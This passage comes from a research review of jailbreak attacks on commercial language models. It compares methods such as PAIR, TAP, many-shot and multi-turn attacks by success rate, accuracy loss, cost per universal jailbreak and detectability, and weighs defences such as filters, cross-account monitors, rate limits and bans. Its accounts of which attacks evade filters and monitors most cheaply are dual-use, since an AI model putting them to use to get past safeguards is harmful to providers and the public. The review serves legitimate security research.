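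A judge model classifies the target's response as a refusal or not, which sets the first factor to 0 or 1. It also rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a scale of 1 to 5 that is then converted to a scale of 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets 0.75 and 0.5, which average to a final score of 0.625.

To check the score, the researchers hired five people to rate 1,361 responses. The score differed from the median human rating by 0.077 on average. Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success gave results that were on average 0.484 higher than the human ratings, almost half the scale.

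On the three commercial models, He and colleagues reported average StrongREJECT scores of 0.120 for repeated sampling, 0.102 for the templates, 0.329 for ReNeLLM and 0.427 for TAP. These averages include requests on which the attack failed, so the low scores for cheap attacks do not show that their successful answers are poor. An attack that rarely works will have a low average even if its few successes are excellent.

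Dividing the average score by the ASR gives an upper limit on the average quality of the successful answers:

| Attack | Average score | ASR | Upper limit for successful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.120 | 7.0% | 1 (no information) |
| Fixed templates | 0.102 | 18.3% | 0.56 |
| TAP | 0.427 | 35.0% | 1 (no information) |
| ReNeLLM | 0.329 | 35.3% | 0.93 |

For repeated sampling, the division gives 1.7, but no answer can score above 1, so some of the method's score must have come from answers that the main judge counted as failures. Its successful answers could have been anywhere from poor to perfect. The templates' successful answers were poor on Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaging at most 0.13, even though the main judge had given each of them its highest harm score. GPT-4o applied both scoring guides, so the difference must come from the instructions.

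### The jailbreak tax

StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is correct, and a confident, detailed answer can be wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy using questions with known answers: 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems, and some competition mathematics. They made models refuse questions on these subjects, either through the system prompt or through further training, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway.

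The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{jail}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and $A_{\text{jail}}$ is its accuracy after the jailbreak on the questions it answered. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the grade-school problems, so a tax of 91% would leave it solving about 8% of those it answered.

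PAIR caused a loss of accuracy of that size on the grade-school problems, and the largest loss in the study was 92%. On the hardest competition problems, PAIR reduced the model's accuracy by more than 80% and TAP by more than 40%. Many-shot prompts with 50 to 200 demonstrations largely preserved accuracy on both biology and mathematics. Attacks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts, so the success rate is a poor guide to the quality of the answers.

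The many-shot attack had a different weakness. It got Llama 3.1 70B to answer the biology questions less than 20% of the time. The original model's accuracy was 79.2%, so one attempt per question would produce correct answers to fewer than 16% of them, compared with 25% from guessing among the four options.

PAIR may lose accuracy partly because its attacker model changes the question while disguising it. The researchers tested a version of PAIR in which they told the attacker model to change only the text around the question. They gave TAP the same instruction, and it still lost a lot of accuracy, so changed questions may not be the whole explanation. The disguise itself may distract the target.

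The largest losses may also overstate the problem for an ordinary safety-trained model. In another test, the researchers reworded mathematics problems to mention harmful subjects, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse most of them. PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest drop in accuracy for any attack was 26%. The researchers measured that drop against problems reworded to mention harmless but equally odd subjects, such as unicorns, so the odd wording shouldn't account for it.

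Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks and found that PAIR and another method that uses an attacker model had the highest StrongREJECT scores. This seems to contradict the finding about PAIR, but the two studies measured different things. PAIR searches for answers that look good to a judge, while the jailbreak tax depends on whether the answers are correct. Results also differ between tests that use similar criteria. Nguyen and colleagues found that, with PAIR, three small open models responded without a refusal phrase to 91% of requests, but only 21% of requests produced an answer that passed a judge using StrongREJECT's criteria. For the fixed fictional template, the figures were 66% and 37%.

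### Do newer models still pay the tax?

More capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken, at least with prepared prompts. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on harmless science questions, mostly biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

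Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit when they compared Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. Of the 28 jailbreaks in the Claude study, 19 put the question in a code, and the stronger Claude models were better at decoding it. The study also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might. None of the 28 jailbreaks needed a language model to construct its prompts, so the results don't show whether the jailbreak tax has also fallen for PAIR and TAP.

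The loss also varied by task. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test on a task for AI agents, some of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. A jailbreak that preserves a model's factual knowledge may therefore still impair its performance on longer tasks.

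Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the question tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would be a perfect match). This is weak evidence about many-shot attacks that use ordinary demonstrations, because Zhu and colleagues use token count as a stand-in for complexity, such as elaborate codes and layered instructions, and a many-shot prompt is long but simple. Nikolić and colleagues found that many-shot prompts preserved accuracy.

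Neither study tested the accuracy of answers obtained through a multi-turn jailbreak. These answers could be less accurate if the attacker model distorts the question, as it may do in PAIR, or more accurate if the attacker uses the conversation to correct mistakes and ask for missing details.

### Reacting to a refusal

An attacker who sends a fixed prompt learns from a refusal only that the prompt failed. They can send it again or try another, but they can't use the target's reply to improve the next attempt, the way Crescendo and TAP do. In a conversation, an attacker can also ask for more detail after an incomplete answer.

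The evidence that this ability improves success is mixed. It seemed to help in MT-JailBench, and TAP's success rate fell less from the open to the commercial models than those of repeated sampling and the templates. But on gpt-oss-120b, repeated sampling succeeded on 36% of requests within 20 calls and TAP on 31%. That model's refusals are uniform, so they may give an attacker little useful information.

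Fixed prompts are also easier to patch, because a developer can add a known prompt to the target's safety training. Souly and colleagues found that two versions of an attack that adds optimised text to a request worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. They suggest that developers may have trained the newer models against such text. CodeAttack's published templates did poorly on GPT-5 and the other commercial models, which patching could also explain. However, those models could be harder to jailbreak in general, and neither study tested one model before and after a patch.

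Reusing a jailbreak prompt for many requests saves the attacker effort, but it can also make the prompt detectable. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a detector that takes the suspicious part of a prompt, attaches a range of harmful requests to it and sends each combination to a model. If the model produces enough different kinds of harmful output, the detector labels the prompt a jailbreak. The researchers set the threshold to keep false alarms below 1%.

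The same method might work on a reusable set of many-shot demonstrations, though this is an untested inference. It would be harder to apply when an attacker model writes a new conversation for each request, because there is no fixed text to test.

### Being noticed

A provider can notice an attack from the content of one message or from a pattern across many. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, measured how many attacks got past filters that check the input before it reaches the target. The table shows the share that four of these filters let through when protecting Llama 3 8B.

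| Attack | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts collected online | 56.3% | 0% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| TAP | 46.0% | 94.0% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| ActorAttack (multi-turn, prepared) | 96.7% | 99.5% | 75.7% | 74.0% |
| X-Teaming (multi-turn, adaptive) | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The two multi-turn attacks were much harder for the filters to catch. Spreading the request over several messages seems to matter more than using an attacker model or adapting to the filter. TAP uses an attacker model, but WildGuard and GuardReasoner still blocked more than 90% of its prompts. ActorAttack was hard to catch even though it used the same prepared conversations against every filter.

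The comparison is somewhat unfair to fixed prompts. They came from a public collection, so the filters' developers may already have trained on them or similar prompts. A conversation can also pass a filter and still fail to jailbreak the model. Even against the unprotected Llama model, ActorAttack succeeded on only 23% of its requests, while X-Teaming succeeded on 91%.

A component that costs nothing to run may still make an attack more likely to be flagged. He et al. tested ReCode on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without the attack's code template. With the template, the service's content filter flagged 40.4% of calls, and the attack succeeded on 46 of the 100 requests. Without it, the filter flagged 15.1% of calls, and the attack succeeded on 57. There were about 14 flagged calls per success with the template and 3 without it. The researchers don't treat this as proof that the template caused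 the flags, because they didn't test every combination of components.

Repeated attempts leave another kind of evidence. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar activity from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. Over two months, six testers tried more than 100,000 times to get AI agents to carry out prohibited hacking tasks undetected by the monitor. It flagged ordinary jailbreaks more often as related activity built up across sessions, because the testers reused variants of the same attack even when they switched accounts.

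Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose as the preceding text grew from under 2,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 8,000, but not beyond that. If other kinds of attack follow this pattern, a multi-turn attacker risks more by restarting many times than by continuing one conversation. The monitor was designed to detect hacking by AI agents, so it may not work as well on other requests.

An attack can also keep nearly all of the target's accuracy but be very conspicuous. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 2% of its accuracy under one automated search method. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that the search used 660,000 to 800,000 queries and drew many flags. They ran it on accounts exempt from bans and think ordinary accounts would probably have been banned.

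None of these experiments measured how easily a provider can detect a many-shot prompt, so the expectations here are plausible but untested. The prompt contains many harmful exchanges in one place, which should give a filter that reads all of it ample evidence of an attack. Reusing the demonstrations would also create near-identical requests that a monitor could group together. However, a many-shot attack needs few calls, and length alone is weak evidence because ordinary customers also send long documents and conversations. Repeated sampling may be conspicuous because it sends many oddly spelled versions of one request.

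### What each method saves and loses

The figures in this table come from different experiments, so they show where each method is weak but not precisely how the methods rank. "Untested" means that no study discussed so far measured that property.

| Method | Resources saved | Success on commercial models | Loss of accuracy | Can react to a refusal? | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Attacker calls, prompt writing | 7% on average within 20 calls | Untested | No | Many target calls; detection untested |
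| Fixed templates | Attacker calls, most target calls | 18% on average within 20 calls | 8% to 33% on average, depending on the Claude model | No | Four filters let through 0% to 56% of public prompts |
| Many-shot | Attacker calls, most target calls | About 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro; newer models untested | Small on Llama 3.1; newer models untested | No | Few calls but long prompts; detection untested |
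| Attacker model, single prompts (PAIR, TAP) | Human labour | TAP: 35% on average within 20 calls | Up to about 90% for PAIR on Llama 3.1; newer models untested | Yes | Four filters let through 6% to 94% of TAP's prompts |
| Attacker model, multi-turn | Human labour, prepared demonstrations | 18% to 25% on GPT-5 for the two best attacks, with 10 calls and strict judging | Untested | Yes, if it writes messages as it goes | Four filters let through 96% to 100% of X-Teaming's attacks; repeated sessions are easier to flag |

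## What does it cost to break a deployed system, and which defences raise the price?

In tests from June and July 2026, finding a reusable jailbreak cost about \$58 on average against Grok 4.5 and \$278 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers credit layered defences for these stronger results, but they didn't test the layers separately. Defences also hinder attackers in different ways. For example, good filters increase the expert time an attack takes, while usage limits restrict the number of calls to the target model.

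### How the tests worked

Timm and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI tested commercial systems through the interfaces that customers use. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that succeed on at least 75% of requests in at least one of five high-risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk about the UK AI Security Institute's testing, describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information. A harmful project usually takes many questions, so a single harmful answer is much less useful than such a recipe.

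The researchers built their attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations, of which they tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer. Some attacks included a few invented exchanges, like a very short many-shot prompt, and some added a fixed follow-up message. None changed in response to the target's replies.

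Running every combination on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds.

| Round | Requests per domain | Success needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 | 50% |
| 3 | 72 | 75% |

A response counted as a success only if three automated judges agreed that it complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the expected harmful detail.

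| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average spending per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | \$58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | \$278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

No combination reached the 75% threshold in biology on any of these models, but the judges' errors may be part of the reason. People who checked 600 responses found that the judges had missed a third of the real biology jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and fail the test. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because ten expert combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no passing combination in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in the cyber domain, where the judges missed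 11% of real jailbreaks.

Judge errors are less likely to explain the results for Claude and GPT. The reviewers read 100 responses from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no jailbreaks.

### What the dollar figures mean

The \$58 and \$278 are the total spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, so the search cost about \$3,700 on Grok and \$5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and the average doesn't show whether the 63 found on Grok are different attacks or small variations on a few.

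Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first universal one:

$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\big[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\big] \times \frac{|V|}{\sum_v s_v q_v} \times R$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one attempt. The attacker screens each combination with $K_1 = 8$ attempts and runs the full test of $K = 103$ attempts only on combinations that pass. The square bracket is the expected number of attempts per combination, where $\bar{s}$ is the average chance of passing the screen. The fraction is the number of combinations the attacker can expect to try, where $|V|$ is the number of combinations in the pool and $s_v q_v$ is the chance that combination $v$ passes both the screen and the full test. $R$ is 1 if the successful combinations are all distinct and larger if many are near-copies.

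Suppose, using invented figures, that an attempt costs 1 cent, a tenth of combinations pass the screen, one in twenty passes both tests, and $R$ is 2. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination on average, and the expected cost is \$7. Without the screen, every combination would need 103 attempts and the expected cost would be about \$41.

With this method, breaking the deployed systems costs \$102 to \$206 per domain on Grok 4.5 and \$307 to \$581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. Without the screen, the cost rises to between \$719 and \$954 on Grok and between \$1,900 and \$6,200 on Gemini. An efficient testing procedure can therefore save an attacker more than choosing Grok over Gemini.

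The method also affects which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok in cyber, its weakest domain, at \$24. Under the one-at-a-time method, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains to break. The announcement also describes a \$58 attack that worked in every domain, which conflicts with the report's finding of no universal jailbreak in biology.

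### What a lower bound can show

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers could calculate only a lower bound on the cost. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such combinations work. The researchers estimate that finding a working combination would then cost more than \$14,200 on average, if one exists.

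The bound is the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology. It mostly reflects how much the researchers tested, so it can't show which of the two strongest systems is harder to break. The claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" is also based on comparing this bound with the average spending of \$58. Using the one-at-a-time method for both gives a bound 69 to 139 times Grok's cost, depending on the domain.

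The bound doesn't cover adaptive attacks such as Crescendo, PAIR and TAP, which revise their prompts after seeing the target's replies, so the results provide little evidence of what these attacks would cost. Timm and colleagues left them out partly because running an adaptive search for every request would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against strong defences, where fixed prompts stop making progress.

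In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced boundary point jailbreaking, an automated attack that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. The search took at least 660,000 queries and was flagged many times. A system can resist every prepared prompt in a test and still be vulnerable to an attacker who can make that many queries.

### A universal jailbreak and a single answer have different prices

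An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak, so its price is a fixed cost. Suppose someone pays \$58 for one that works on 75% of requests, and each later call costs 1 cent. The expected cost per success is \$77 if they have one request, 79 cents if they have 100, and 9 cents if they have 1,000.

An attacker who wants a single answer wouldn't need a universal jailbreak. They could stop at the first combination that answered their question, even if it failed on every other question, and skip the 103 attempts that confirm it is reliable. One answer could therefore cost far less than \$58 on the same system. But a low price per answer doesn't imply a cheap universal jailbreak, since the attacker may have to start a new search for each question.

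Security teams may soon have a standard way to record this difference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and their ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

### What expert skill is worth

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so skill made each combination about 12 times as likely to work. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%, a factor of about 26.

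Skill also reduces the number of calls to the target. The first round tested each combination on 40 requests, so random search made about 635 first-round calls per universal jailbreak found on Grok and about 2,200 on Gemini, compared with about 52 and 87 for the expert's combinations. Later rounds added calls, especially for the expert's combinations, because more of them survived.

The published dollar figures omit this skill because they cover only random search, which needs no judgement once the toolkit exists. The cost of the expert's attacks would have to include the red-teamer's time. At a hypothetical wage of \$50 an hour, \$278 pays for about five and a half hours and \$58 for just over one. An expert who took longer than that to find a universal jailbreak would cost more than random search, at least for an attacker who already had the toolkit.

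An attacker may be able to copy some of this expertise. The red-teamer mostly used a small set of effective techniques and left out weak ones, so a list of the effective ones would provide much of the advantage. The expert's attacks also did best in the domains where random search had done well, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across models and domains. Timm and colleagues conclude that skill made attacks on known weak points more effective but didn't uncover new kinds of weakness.

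### How many hours experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the effort an attack takes in working time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for some kinds of harmful request. According to Davies, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. At \$50 an hour, the labour cost rises from about \$8 to \$350, though specialists in this work probably earn more.

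The institute's testers broke every system they tried. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI's staff got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards in 2025, even though GPT-5 had stronger safeguards than OpenAI's earlier o3 model. OpenAI fixed the weakness before release.

Protection also varies by subject. Davies reports about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A single figure for a whole system can therefore hide large differences between subjects, as the Grok 4.5 results for biology and the other domains also suggest.

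Davies found that capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks ($R^2 = 0.097$), and he attributes the safety gains to engineering investment. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets are harder to break, but the two findings may be compatible. Panfilov's team used other models as attackers and studied the capability gap between attacker and target. The institute's experts attacked systems with very different safeguards, which could easily outweigh the effect of capability.

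Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models released since the FAR.AI tests. It uses single-turn and multi-turn attacks to estimate the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, the estimate in November 2026 was 1.4% on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon. These rates don't show what a universal jailbreak would cost, because an attack that works on one request may fail on the next.

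### Which cost each defence raises

| Defence | What becomes scarcer for the attacker | What ordinary users may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Prepared prompts that still work | Answers to harmless requests that look harmful |
| Changing the prompt before the model reads it | Usable demonstrations | Accuracy on legitimate prompts with many examples |
| Input and output filters | Expert time, successful attempts | Wrongly blocked answers, extra computation |
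| More reasoning before each answer | Successful turns in a conversation | Time and money |
| Monitoring across conversations and accounts | Attempts that look unrelated | Some privacy |
| Rate limits | Target calls or tokens per day | Speed on large jobs |
| Account bans | Accounts | Access, if the provider makes a mistake |

### Training against known prompts

Safety training can make prepared jailbreak prompts less effective than plain requests. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested three well-known prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona. With five calls per request, none succeeded on any of 100 requests to GPT-4o, and none succeeded on more than 1% with Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests succeeded 7% of the time with GPT-4o and 5% with Claude Sonnet 4.

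But training a model against one kind of prompt doesn't necessarily protect it against others. In the same study, a template that disguised the request succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, with up to 36 calls per request.

When a developer doesn't patch a known jailbreak, an attacker can reuse it with almost no preparation. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that a jailbreak shared on social media for the previous version worked without any changes. The evaluation estimated that another attack took the attacker about 150 minutes, or \$125 at a hypothetical wage of \$50 an hour.

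### Defences against many-shot attacks

In tests by Anil and colleagues, safety training didn't slow the gains from added demonstrations, so an attacker can cheaply offset the training with a longer prompt. If training forces an attacker to use 256 demonstrations instead of 64, the input cost of each attempt rises from about 0.7 cents to 2.8 cents at GPT-4.1-mini's prices. The context window sets a firmer limit, which is about 3,700 demonstrations for a million-token window.

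Classifying and modifying the prompt before the model read it worked much better. In one of their tests, this defence cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of 50 target calls per success, up from 1.6. With 256 demonstrations and no caching, the input cost per success would rise from about 5 cents to \$1.40. This is a single result from a 2024 system, and an attacker who knew about the defence might find a way around it.

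Ackerman and Panickssery later combined training with sanitising the input, which means removing or altering parts of the prompt that the attack relies on. Each measure helped somewhat, and together they greatly weakened many-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. The model could still learn from harmless examples and hold ordinary conversations. This matters because a crude defence would also make the model worse at using the long lists of examples that developers legitimately put in prompts. Shortening the context window would stop the longest attacks too, but it would also restrict every customer with a long document.

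### Filters

A many-shot prompt or a disguised request may get past an input filter but produce an answer that an output filter flags as harmful. Timm and colleagues recommend using both filters, along with monitors of the model's reasoning or internal signals. They base this on defences that developers already use and on their own experience of attacks, but they didn't measure how much each defence adds.

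*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the best-known public test of such filters. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. At \$50 an hour, that labour would cost \$150,000. A later version, designed to be less strict, refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

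Anthropic has since reduced both the compute that filtering requires and the share of ordinary requests it refuses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a filter that uses little compute to check all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second filter that uses more. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. It also judges each answer in the context of the conversation, which makes it better suited to multi-turn attacks than a filter that reads one message at a time.

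Combining filters can multiply the attacker's work. Suppose two filters each stop 80% of attacks and block 0.5% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, only 4% of attacks get through both, so the attacker needs an average of 25 attempts per success instead of 5. Together, the filters block about 1% of harmless requests. But if the same disguise fools both filters, the second adds no protection and still blocks some harmless requests.

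Luo and Han compared 15 defences against single-turn attacks and found that none was best in every situation. Well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Luo and Han limited the number of calls for each type of attack and kept the same limits when they added defences, so an attacker who makes more calls might do better.

Researchers need to measure false refusals as well as blocked attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. Without the second part, a model that refused everything would get the top score. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, so a provider with many legitimate users in biology or security may want to check the two rates separately.

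### Defences for whole conversations

A model that resists single-prompt attacks can still be vulnerable over a conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Attack success rose from 2.19% in a single turn to 11.16% over several turns on Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4. Amazon's three Nova models, however, were more vulnerable to single prompts than to multi-turn attacks.

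The success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was almost 45 percentage points lower with the model's reasoning mode on. The extra reasoning may help the model detect where a conversation is heading. It also makes ordinary users wait longer, and they usually pay for the additional output. If a 400-token answer needs 1,600 tokens of reasoning, the output costs five times as much.

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that links conversations across accounts. To avoid such a monitor, an attacker has to write attacks that look unrelated, which takes more skill or a better attacker model. Using such a monitor also means the provider has to keep and compare records of conversations from many customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

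### Rate limits and account bans

Rate limits slow search-based attacks the most. Under a hypothetical limit of 1,000 calls a day per account, the first round of FAR.AI's random search would take less than a day per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and a little over two days on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Boundary point jailbreaking would take at least 660 days with one account, or at least one day with 660 accounts. The limit wouldn't affect a many-shot attack that uses ten calls.

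A token limit would affect many-shot attackers first, because their prompts are so long. It would also slow down customers who analyse long documents. A provider worried about both many-shot attacks and attacks that make many calls needs to limit both tokens and calls.

Bans add the cost of replacing accounts, which FAR.AI's dollar estimates don't include. If a provider closed accounts after ten flags, He and colleagues' attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 would use up about 1.4 accounts per success with its code template and 0.3 without it. An attack with low API charges could become expensive if new accounts require a verified identity or a fresh payment card.

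Automatic bans can lock out many innocent customers, because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's million customers are attackers, and a monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers. The provider could have staff review each case before closing an account, but that costs money and gives attackers more time.

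Filters outside the model, rate limits and bans work only while the provider controls access. Anyone can run a model with public weights on their own hardware without these defences, so Artificial Analysis tests such models without separate safety filters. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.
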